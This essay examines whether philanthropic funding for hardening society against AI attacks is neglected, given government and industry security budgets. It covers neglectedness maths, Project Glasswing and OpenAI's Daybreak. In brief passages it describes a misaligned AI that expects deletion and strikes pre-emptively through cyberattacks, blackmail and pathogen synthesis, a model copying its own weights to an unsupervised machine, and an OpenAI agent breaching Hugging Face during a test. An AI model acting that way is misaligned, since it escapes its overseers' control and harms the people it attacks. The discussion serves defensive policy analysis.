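# Is Hardening Society Against AI Neglected, Given Existing Government and Industry Security Spending?

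## What hardening against AI means, and when a cause counts as neglected

Hardening society against artificial intelligence means changing software, essential services, biological defences and emergency plans so that they are harder for a hostile AI system, or a person using one, to attack or take over. Governments, companies and philanthropists can all pay for it. Philanthropists have the hardest choice, because governments and companies already spend heavily on security for reasons that have little to do with AI, and many donors follow a rule of thumb that an extra dollar achieves less where much has already been spent. How far that rule applies here depends on what counts as hardening and on some assumptions behind the rule.

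### Defences outside the AI system

Software repair is the clearest example of hardening. Programs contain flaws that let intruders take control, and defenders can prevent this by finding and fixing the flaws before attackers do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on safety methods for AI that roughly matches human ability across most tasks, proposes tools for patching critical infrastructure quickly, in preparation for AI systems that are good at hacking, and suggests working with power utilities to do the patching.

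Power grids, hospitals and water utilities need more than software patches, since an intruder who gets in can do physical damage. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a defensive AI model that learns a grid's normal readings and flags hidden code running at a substation, or odd voltage flows, before any equipment breaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) lists the cruder measure of dividing the network into segments, so that automated systems can shut off the infected part while backup equipment keeps critical functions running.

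Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines and remove the developer's safeguards. AI developers therefore have to guard the computers that hold the weights against thieves and against the model itself, which might copy its weights to an unsupervised machine.

Biological defence includes checks on companies that make DNA to order. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article suggests that a model inside the production process could compare every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments. Biological defence also includes early detection of outbreaks, which helps whatever the origin of the disease.

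The remaining example is a plan to detect and shut down a rogue AI system, one its operators no longer control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides the preparation into two parts. The first is maintaining the physical and institutional conditions that would still let people contain a system, however capable it becomes. The second is preparing society for the damage containment would do, because cutting off a rogue system might mean restricting or switching off infrastructure across a whole country. Hospitals, for example, would need to be able to run during a shutdown of data networks.

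Writers on AI policy have several names for these measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses "adaptation", which it defines as reducing the expected harm from advanced AI, taking as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a related essay, lists ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against the initial harm and remedy what follows. Hardening is narrower. It covers defence, and includes avoidance and remedy only to the extent that they make an attack harder to carry out.

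Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, by changing how developers train the model and what it ends up trying to do. Hardening leaves the model alone and strengthens the defences an attack by it would meet. Neither is enough on its own. A perfectly aligned system will still do harm if its user wants harm done, which is partly why otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, conclude that the world could face an existential threat even after researchers had solved alignment as a technical problem. They also note that defences which rely on very powerful AI would work only if that AI were itself reliably aligned. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls resilience measures highly tractable, in contrast to alignment, which remains technically uncertain, and slowing AI development, which is politically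 contentious. That seems fair for screening DNA orders, but it is much less obvious for a plan that has to work however capable the rogue system becomes.

People want defences in place beforehand largely because they fear a sudden takeover. In a rapid takeoff, AI systems improve AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months, which would give defenders little warning. An attack might come even before such a takeoff. otto.barten and Martin describe a "blitz" in which a misaligned system, still inside its developer's laboratory, expects to be deleted or replaced and so gambles on an early strike. It uses mass cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, blackmail, and attempts to have someone synthesise a known pathogen. In the slower takeover they also describe, an AI system first works its way into the economy and gathers resources. A water utility might have years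 to replace its control equipment during a slow takeover, but in a blitz it would have to rely on what it had already installed. otto.barten and Martin acknowledge that both scenarios rely on extrapolation and thought experiments. In a comment on their post, Seth Herd doubts that such defences would hold against an AI system that could strategise at a superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap, though perhaps a crucial one, that would provide months to years of improved safety.

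### How donors compare causes

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find where money and work do the most good. They commonly compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Robert Wiblin set out a quantitative version in 2016 for a careers-advice charity, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, building on an earlier one by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He splits the good that an extra dollar does into a product:

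good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle quantities cancel, so the equation is true by construction. It is useful because each bracket may be easier to estimate than the whole. Importance, which the article calls "scale", is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. Tractability, or "solvability", is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness, the last bracket, depends only on how much money or labour the problem already receives.

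Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave the same decomposition in a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, as a product of derivatives. With V for value, S for the share of the problem solved and x for total resources, it reads:

dV/dx = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ dx/x) × (1/x)

The final term is one over the total work. Cotton-Barratt prefers to call it "uncrowdedness", because people also use "neglected" to mean that an area deserves more than it gets. In the same talk he says that priority can mean either how much the world should spend on a problem in total or how much good the next bit of spending would do. So someone can consistently believe that society should spend enormous sums on hardening and that a private donor should give to something else.

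To get from the decomposition to a rule, donors need a guess about how value grows with spending. The usual guess is a logarithm:

V(x) = k ln x, so V′(x) = k/x

Here k combines importance and tractability, and measures how much good a given proportional increase in resources does. Doubling the money always adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whether the cause starts from a million dollars or a billion. The next dollar is worth k/x, which falls as x rises.

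If one hypothetical cause receives $100 billion a year and another receives $1 billion, and k is equal for both, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the smaller cause. A gift of $10 million raises the smaller budget by 1 per cent and the larger by 0.01 per cent. 80,000 Hours scores causes on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and it would give the smaller cause 4 for neglectedness and the larger 0. With all else equal, the smaller cause would then lead by four points in total score, which is where the organisation's staff begin to feel reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another. They treat a lead of three points or less as a close call.

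All else may well not be equal. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, considers what happens if the other funders share a donor's values and knowledge. They would move money to the causes where it did most good until the next dollar did the same good in every funded cause. The $100 billion cause would then be large because its k was 100 times greater, and a newcomer would gain nothing by preferring the small one. Real funders are not like that, but the point holds in a weaker form wherever they are partly informed. 80,000 Hours accepts that a small budget is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as undervaluing future generations. The post recommends looking for such a reason directly.

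Even with k equal, the hundredfold figure depends on three assumptions: that x includes the right spending, that returns diminish from the first dollar, and that x does not change when a donor arrives.

### Which spending belongs in x

People often help to solve a problem without meaning to, which 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. It gives the example of ageing, where few researchers work directly on preventing the causes but much of biomedical research helps by answering related questions. Security spending that nobody intended as a defence against AI is another clear case of indirect effort.

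Suppose the larger cause's $100 billion consists of $1 billion for defences against AI attackers and $99 billion for ordinary security. If a dollar of ordinary security spending helps against AI as much as a targeted dollar, x is $100 billion and the smaller cause keeps its hundredfold advantage. If it doesn't help at all, x is $1 billion and the advantage disappears. If it helps a tenth as much, x is $10.9 billion and the advantage is about elevenfold. The answer therefore depends largely on how much ordinary security spending is assumed to help against AI.

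80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort in neglectedness and adjusts for indirect effort under tractability. In the example, this means setting x at $1 billion, then lowering the estimate of how much of the problem a doubling would solve, because a second targeted billion would raise the effective total by only about 9 per cent. Done consistently, this gives the same result as the weighted sum. A donor who skips the tractability adjustment will overrate the cause elevenfold.

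Narrowly defined problems also tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as combating malaria does beside global health. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could use this to make a problem look more or less urgent. This is very easy to do with hardening, which looks crowded when defined as "security" and almost empty when defined as "protecting small water utilities from AI agents". The safeguard is to assess importance and neglectedness for the same problem, so that a donor who counts only the utilities' budgets in x also counts only the harm that attacks on utilities would do. Comparisons between problems should also count spending the same way for each. If general security spending counts towards hardening, then what AI companies spend on making their products follow instructions arguably counts towards alignment.

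### Whether returns diminish from the first dollar

Cotton-Barratt argues for the logarithmic curve by modelling a field as many separate problems. In this model, difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems in each tenfold band as in the next. Hard problems bring no more benefit, on average, than easy ones, and no single discovery brings far more than the others. If people solve the easy problems first, each band costs about ten times as much to clear as the one before and brings about the same benefit. Total benefit therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

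The order of work matters only moderately. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, people work on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources cuts the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 expected from logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. Some historical evidence also fits logarithmic returns. Annual spending on new drugs grew exponentially while the number of US approvals rose along a roughly straight line, though Cotton-Barratt grants that the loss of easy discoveries may not fully explain this.

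He claims the law only "over a reasonable range", and expects it to fail at the beginning and the end of a field. As x approaches zero, k/x grows without limit, so the first dollar given to an untouched cause would be infinitely valuable. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Returns may also diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If value grew with the square root of spending, the next dollar would be worth k/(2√x), and the gap between the two invented causes would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold.

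Returns might rise at first. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, points out that pioneers have to build knowledge from nothing, staff an organisation with beginners and persuade people to care about a problem they have never heard of. In an interview that saulius quotes beneath the post, the philosopher William MacAskill says returns follow an S-curve, increasing while people work out how to contribute and diminishing afterwards. A small gift to a cause on the lower part of the curve may achieve very little, while one large enough to cover the set-up costs does well. The k/x rule ranks the cause with the fewest resources highest whatever the size of the gift.

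The returns to defending against an attacker also depend on how the defences combine. otto.barten and Martin discuss the "Swiss cheese" model, where several imperfect layers together stop most attacks. Each new layer then helps a little, and diminishing returns are plausible. But they also warn that if an AI system can take over by winning in a single domain, such as biological weapons, strong defences in every other domain will not stop it. In that case, spending that closes nine out of ten routes achieves little until somebody closes the tenth, so returns rise steeply near the end. Hardening probably involves both kinds of problem, so a single smooth curve is a simplification.

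### Whether x stays fixed when a donor enters

The k/x rule assumes that everyone else's spending is fixed. In the algebra in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, other people's resources stay the same "regardless of what decision you make". In practice, a gift can change what others do. Crowding out happens when one funder's gift causes another funder to spend less. GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, mostly in global health, calls this "funging" in *Revisiting leverage* (2018).

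The counterfactual effect of a gift is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Measured in money added to a cause, it is

D(1 − c)

where D is the gift and c is the share of it that other funders withdraw. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* imagines a $10 million grant for childhood vaccination in a fictional country. If the government would have paid for the whole programme anyway, c is 1 and the grant adds nothing to vaccination; the children would have had their vaccines, and the government now has $10 million for something less useful. If nobody else would have paid, c is 0 and the full $10 million counts. Most cases fall in between, and then c is a probability that someone has to guess. For one malaria programme, GiveWell's researchers put the chance of another large funder stepping in at 20 per cent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 per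 cent in Togo, which would make the expected effect of a $10 million gift $8 million in the first place and $3.5 million in the second. A member of its staff, answering a reader who wondered where such numbers came from, agreed that they were subjective.

With crowding out included in the earlier rule, a donated dollar is worth (1 − c)k/x. This can cancel the advantage of a small budget. If other funders withdraw 90 cents from the $1 billion cause for every dollar donated, and withdraw nothing from the $100 billion cause, the smaller cause's hundredfold advantage falls to tenfold. If they withdraw 99 cents, the advantage disappears.

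The share c can also be negative, because a gift sometimes draws in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. GiveWell calls this leverage. If a $10 million gift brings in $3 million from a company, c is −0.3 and the cause gains $13 million. The formula leaves out what the company would otherwise have done with its $3 million, just as it leaves out the good that displaced money does in its new use. GiveWell shows how to account for this with a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so the charity gets credit for 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. Dividing the combined $10,000 by 1,000 lives would have given $10 each. Donors still have reason to distrust the lower figure. GiveWell (2011) observed that the more leverage a donor claims,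 the more likely it is that the other party is leveraging the donor, since a partner who already covers most of a project's cost might have been willing to cover all of it.

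## The case that existing security budgets leave donors little to add

Governments and companies already pay for much of the work of hardening society against AI. Banks buy their own defences, states run cyber agencies, and in 2026 two of the largest AI developers began giving security tools away. A donor who favours neglected causes will suspect that the next dollar does more good elsewhere, and alignment research is an obvious candidate.

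This argument combines points made by security executives, AI companies and market analysts, though none of those named below concludes that donors have little to add. The argument is that people who own computer systems buy protection because they lose money when attackers get in, and states pay for much of what owners don't because they treat defence as a core duty. Most of what they buy works whether or not attackers use AI. Together they spend far more than any foundation could give, and AI companies now subsidise the defenders who can't afford the tools. Alignment research has no such customers, so a gift there is less likely to replace money that would have come anyway.

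### Why owners and states pay without a donor's help

Suppose a bank faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $100 million. Its first $1 million of security cuts the chance to 5 per cent, which saves $5 million a year on average. The second million cuts it to 3 per cent and saves $2 million. A third would cut it to 2.5 per cent and save only $500,000, which is less than it costs, so the bank doesn't spend it.

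A donor who pays for the second million changes nothing, because the bank would have bought that protection itself. Crowding out is complete (c = 1, in the terms used earlier). A donor who pays for the third million spends $1 million to avoid $500,000 of losses. The gift does badly in both cases because the bank has behaved sensibly. The example assumes that the whole $100 million falls on the bank, which critics of the argument dispute.

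Large companies do seem to be spending in this way. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* describes security chiefs at major companies as "flush with expanded budgets" to fend off attacks that use AI. Evan Peña, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios about executives who have new money and their boards' support, and who are choosing between attack simulations, searches for software flaws, penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in) and rewards for outsiders who report bugs. These companies are struggling to decide how to spend their money, and a donor can't decide that for them.

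They also have a great deal to lose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, but warns that the figure is hard to pin down. In late August 2026, many of the companies exposed to such losses signed an open letter on cyber defence. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon joined more than 100 companies in warning that time was running short to strengthen defences before AI-driven attacks spread. OpenAI counts more than 150 signatories from cybersecurity, technology, critical infrastructure, finance and AI.

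The letter helps the argument in one respect, since companies that publicly warn about a threat will find it awkward to leave charity to pay for dealing with it. It also weakens the argument a little, because the signatories include some of the world's biggest buyers of security, and they evidently don't think that what they and others have bought so far is enough.

States have their own reasons to pay for security. Anthropic calls the protection of critical infrastructure "a top national security priority for democratic countries". OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* assumes that governments and national cyber agencies protect the systems on which people and economies depend. This can take a lot of work in wartime. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, according to OpenAI, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications.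 Unlike a foundation, a government can also order a power company to replace a vulnerable control system, prosecute intruders and tax people to pay for both.

The earlier calculation showed that whether hardening looks neglected depends on how much a dollar of general security spending helps against AI attackers. Practitioners mostly think it helps a lot. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that companies can start by putting more effort into the fundamentals, such as detecting threats, responding to incidents and repairing weaknesses. He scorned the idea that AI developers have an easy fix to sell. Anthropic, one of those developers, gives similar advice in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). It recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and full activity logs, and grants that the advice "is not new".

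That is good evidence about intruders who use 2026 AI models against a company's network. It is weaker evidence about far more capable systems, and it is irrelevant to DNA screening and to plans for shutting down a rogue AI.

### How small a foundation's gift would be

The best-known totals for commercial security spending come from Gartner, a market research firm. Gartner (2025) put organisations' worldwide spending on information security software and services at $213 billion for 2025. Software Strategies Blog reports a newer Gartner forecast of $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027.

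Gartner (2026) expects organisations in Australia to spend more than AU$7.5 billion on information security in 2026, about half of it on services such as consulting and outsourced monitoring. Gartner (2026) also forecasts that the market for "securing AI", which covers products that help organisations use AI safely and within the rules, will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027.

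| What the total counts | Year | Total | Share that a gift of 100 million would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security, worldwide, bought by organisations (Gartner) | 2025 | $213 billion | 0.047% |
| The same (Gartner, relayed by Software Strategies Blog) | 2026 | $247.5 billion | 0.040% |
| The same (Gartner, relayed by Software Strategies Blog) | 2027, forecast | $276.1 billion | 0.036% |
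| Information security, Australia, bought by organisations (Gartner) | 2026, forecast | AU$7.5 billion | 1.3% (gift in Australian dollars) |
| Products for securing AI, worldwide (Gartner) | 2026 | $2.8 billion | 3.5% |
| The same (Gartner) | 2027, forecast | $4.8 billion | 2.1% |

A hundred million dollars is a very large gift for almost any foundation, but the world's organisations spend that much on information security about every three and a half hours. Gartner forecasts that this spending will grow by $28.6 billion between 2026 and 2027, which is 286 times the size of that gift.

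These figures are market forecasts rather than official budgets, and they cover only what organisations buy, so they exclude a military cyber command's own staff and operations. For software and networks, adding that public money would make the donor's share even smaller, so the commercial total is enough for the argument. A market total for information security doesn't include biodefence, so a donor there would have to compare a gift with the budget of the biodefence programme itself. A gift of $100 million would be 1 per cent of a $10 billion programme and 10 per cent of a $1 billion one.

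The $2.8 billion in the row for securing AI is mostly for securing companies' own use of AI, such as controlling which AI tools employees may use or protecting the AI applications they build. It does not measure the world's spending on defence against AI attackers.

Under the logarithmic rule set out earlier, a gift's effect depends on the proportional increase it makes. In a hypothetical rival field that receives $1 billion a year, a $100 million gift is a 10 per cent increase. If the commercial total is counted in full, a given proportional increase in hardening would have to be worth about 236 times as much as in the rival field for the same gift to do as much good. That ratio falls to about 24 if ordinary security helps against AI only a tenth as much as targeted spending does, and to about 2.4 if it helps a hundredth as much. (These figures leave out existing targeted spending.) The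 argument therefore holds if ordinary spending is heavily discounted, but not if the discount is extreme. The practitioners' advice makes an extreme discount implausible for a corporate network in 2026, but it may be about right for some of the more exotic parts of hardening.

### Project Glasswing

Since 2026, AI developers have begun to subsidise volunteers and small utilities. This weakens the objection that the big security budgets belong to big organisations and that these two groups have nothing.

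Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, before rivals built similar ones. Its staff had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, which anyone may use and modify.

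Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, were joining the project. They included operators and suppliers in power, water and healthcare, sectors that had few members in the first group. In October the company moved the project's members into a wider scheme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

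The model finds flaws quickly. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent to be as serious as the model had rated them.

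Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by then, and they had patched 75. It was early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and took two weeks on average to patch a serious one. But some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims.

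By November the gap had widened. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, tracks the public ledger where Anthropic records its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports his count of 37,966 findings as of 2 November, of which 217 were marked "fixed". Since early September, Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 findings. The ledger, which lists only some of them, had gained about 4,600 entries but just 15 fixes, which Garrity calls "a staggering failure".

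That seems too harsh, because most of those findings had never reached anyone who could fix them. The breakdown of the ledger in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) implies that Anthropic had reported about 5,080 valid flaws to maintainers, so the 217 fixes come to 4 per cent. The ledger probably also misses some repairs. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that it listed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its own dashboard. A later tally from the company, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), gives 629 patched flaws out of 5,087, or about 12 per cent. After some seven months, then, maintainers had repaired between 4 and 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, which is still poor.

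The severity ratings should be discounted too. Garrity found in September that, among the flaws in the ledger rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. He also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that flaws were fixed before attackers could exploit them.

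Checking reported flaws has become a burden in itself. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It launched a free service, OSS Scanner, that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them and leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program that a huge amount of software uses, had assessed or begun to assess 34 reports by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still open.

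Maintainers will also soon have less time to fix serious flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, starting with those reported in January 2027. The company's reason is that other people's models will increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them secret protects users for less time. It has said it will agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and will still settle on a workable rate with maintainers before sending a large batch. The new deadline doesn't cover findings that no person has reviewed.

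A comparison in Anthropic's May update supports the argument about existing budgets. Customers using a commercial tool built on a weaker Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source volunteers with free access to better tools fell behind. Anthropic explains that the businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This fits the argument's prediction that owners with money and staff will fix their own software.

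### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI made a larger offer on 3 September 2026. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access to the company's cyber models, along with training and technical support. OpenAI aims for defenders to use the full amount within six months. The offer is intended for under-resourced operators that a donor might otherwise have chosen to support: water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It began in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

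The company had already tried something similar on a small scale. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. By its account, utility staff reviewed code, developed patches and confirmed fixes without interrupting water service. The September programme adds a training pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides shared cyber defence to thousands of American public bodies.

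If defenders use the $1 billion evenly, they will use about $167 million a month, which is more than the large gift in the table. For a foundation considering buying AI security tools for small water utilities, the biggest problem this case raises is that the seller is offering to give the tools away.

It is harder to establish what has arrived since. Most of the users OpenAI names in its announcements are state bodies. Ukraine's digital ministry got access in late September. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use). The European Union's cyber agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the developers fixed all four. Poland's national response team found six in a router maker's operating system, and the company then released fixes. In a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed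 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, a far higher rate than curl's. Experts screened the reports before they went out, which may explain much of the difference.

These are real results, but work with the EU's cyber agency doesn't show that a rural water company would benefit too. OpenAI also doesn't say that the billion paid for all of this work. Its November account of the European work gives figures for tokens and flaws, but no running total of the subsidy used.

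A later offer is more specific. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* reports that OpenAI and Amazon Web Services will give organisations in essential services $50,000 each in cloud credits for Daybreak models. The credits are valid until 31 March 2027 and capped at $25 million in total, enough for 500 organisations. For organisations that apply directly to OpenAI, the form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

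### What credits cannot pay for

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* says that the $1 billion is credit toward OpenAI's own products. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Glasswing's funding is similar, with $25 of credit for every dollar of cash.

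A credit's face value can differ greatly from what it costs the giver and what it is worth to the recipient. Suppose an AI company gives a water utility $50,000 in credits. The computing might cost the company $20,000, and the utility might have paid only $5,000 for the service on its own. The company will report $50,000 in its press release. Economists would expect the utility to prefer $50,000 in cash, because it could use the money to buy the credits but would probably buy something else.

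Utilities often lack the other resources they need to make use of credits. Credits let a utility search its control software for flaws, but they do not pay for an engineer to test a repair at night or for a new pump controller when the manufacturer no longer issues updates for the old one. Credits also expire, so a utility that needs four months to get its board's approval and hire a contractor may have little time left to use them.

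Subsidies for government bodies can cover only part of the price. OpenAI offers every verified government entity its standard defensive models at half the commercial price, so a town council would still have to pay the other half. The sellers also benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* notes that Anthropic sells protection against the threat that Glasswing publicises. This commercial motive doesn't make the tools worse, but it gives AI companies more reason to subsidise the use of models than the labour that has to follow.

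Paying for AI scanning looks close to pointless while two developers give it away, but paying people to check and repair what the scans find looks more worthwhile than before, because there is now so much more for them to do. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to secure open-source software entirely by finding flaws are likely to fail if they ignore whether projects can respond. Anthropic appears to agree. It gave its cash gifts to bodies that support maintainers, and in June it said it would steadily shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them.

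### Why alignment research lacks such customers

A water company can buy an intrusion detector, but it cannot buy its own small portion of alignment research to protect itself from a misaligned AI system built on another continent. A published method for making AI systems safer is a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they paid, so each possible buyer does best to wait for someone else to fund it. No ministry has long treated alignment as a duty in the way that ministries treat defence, either. A donor's money therefore looks harder to replace in alignment research than in security.

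This is the weakest part of the argument, and none of the security writers above makes it. AI developers do pay for alignment, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product and one that breaks into other companies' systems is a scandal. After an OpenAI agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, a costly safety measure that required no philanthropic funding.

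A more careful argument for funding alignment is that developers do pay for as much of it as their products and reputations need, but a catastrophe would harm everyone else far more than it would harm them. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to security spending by a power company whose failure would black out a city. The comparison then depends on which field has the wider gap between private and public losses, and on how much money each already has.

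### What a budget total measures

Gartner's totals measure what buyers paid. They are evidence that buyers are well defended only if the money bought protection, and there are several reasons it might not have.

Part of the growth in security spending may be paying higher rates for the same hours of work. Gartner reports that in Australia, demand for security staff who understand AI is worsening a talent shortage and pushing organisations towards outside contractors. Budgets can also go unused, as with the executives who told Peña they had money but could not decide what to buy.

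Spending also rises when the danger does, so a larger budget does not necessarily leave people safer than they were before the danger grew. Worldwide security spending is forecast to grow by 11.6 per cent in 2027, on the blog's reading of Gartner. CrowdStrike, a large security company, counted 89 per cent more attacks using AI over the past year, according to Axios. The two percentages measure different things, and the second starts from a low base, but they show how a record budget could coincide with falling safety. Losses are perhaps $500 billion a year, about twice what organisations spend on security, but this does not prove that the spending fails, because nobody knows what the losses would be without it.

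A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that the k/x rule requires only a figure for the resources already committed, which are enormous, and not a measure of protection. This reply works if the problem is a shortage of money and the money is spent where it does the most good. It works less well when a particular kind of labour is scarce. If a few hundred volunteers have ten thousand flaws to deal with, another billion dollars spent on scanning would increase total spending but lengthen the queue, while a small sum spent on the volunteers' time could shorten it.

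A software fix protects users only once they install it. A maintainer can close a flaw in a day, but a water utility running the old version stays exposed until its staff take the system down and update it. Neither Gartner's totals nor the count of fixes in Anthropic's ledger measures how often users install updates.

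## The case that large budgets miss what advanced AI requires

Companies buy security mainly to stop the theft, fraud and extortion they already suffer. An AI system attempting a takeover would run into some of those defences, but stopping it may also require others that no company has a reason to buy, such as a way to disconnect the system from every data centre it has spread to, or officials who have practised resisting blackmail. People who think hardening is neglected argue that donors should count spending on these defences and exclude most of the security industry's sales. They also use economics to explain why owners who spend sensibly on their own behalf would still leave gaps.

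### The Founders Pledge argument

*Building global resilience to AI risks*, an essay by Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, divides defences into three layers. Prevention reduces the chance that anyone deploys a dangerous AI system. Response reduces the chance that a deployed system gains widespread power. Resilience reduces the chance that the resulting catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. The layers overlap because the essay also uses "resilience" for everything between a dangerous system's deployment and the point where it threatens humanity's existence. Most hardening falls under this broader meaning.

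Founders Pledge thinks that a large share of the money goes to prevention, and wants donors to raise what it calls the takeover threshold, the capability level at which an AI system could disempower humanity. It suggests seven ways to do this. Three concern the AI system: mechanisms for shutting it down quickly, clear plans for containing a system that looks capable of takeover, and bans on advanced AI in areas such as nuclear weapons control and critical infrastructure. A fourth is to train key people to resist bribery, blackmail and manipulation. The essay also recommends closing gaps in defences against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a hostile AI system might exploit, and improving general disaster preparedness. The oddest suggestion is to bargain with misaligned AI systems by guaranteeing them some resources, so that they have less to gain from seizing control.

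Commercial security budgets pay for very little on this list. But governments already spend on pandemics, nuclear security and disaster relief, so parts of the list are well funded through those programs. The shutdown mechanisms, containment plans and training against manipulation seem more likely to be neglected.

The essay gives four reasons to fund resilience: it still works after prevention has failed, it helps against several threats at once, philanthropists have relatively neglected it, and it is probably easier than prevention while companies and states are racing to build AI. The second and third reasons are in tension, because the more a measure helps with ordinary disasters, the more likely it is that someone already pays for it. The essay gives no figures for the neglect and considers only philanthropy, so it doesn't rebut the view that governments and companies are already dealing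 with the problem.

It is also dated. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation has since chosen AI resilience as its next major programme. The foundation's first life sciences grants totalled $100 million. If its first resilience grants came to a tenth of that, they would be about six times what Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted in 2025.

That fund is small. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists $1.68 million in grants for the year, of which about $930,000 went to diplomatic dialogues. The fund held another $7.5 million in early December, though donations had been strong late in the year and staff planned to spend most of the money over the following quarters.

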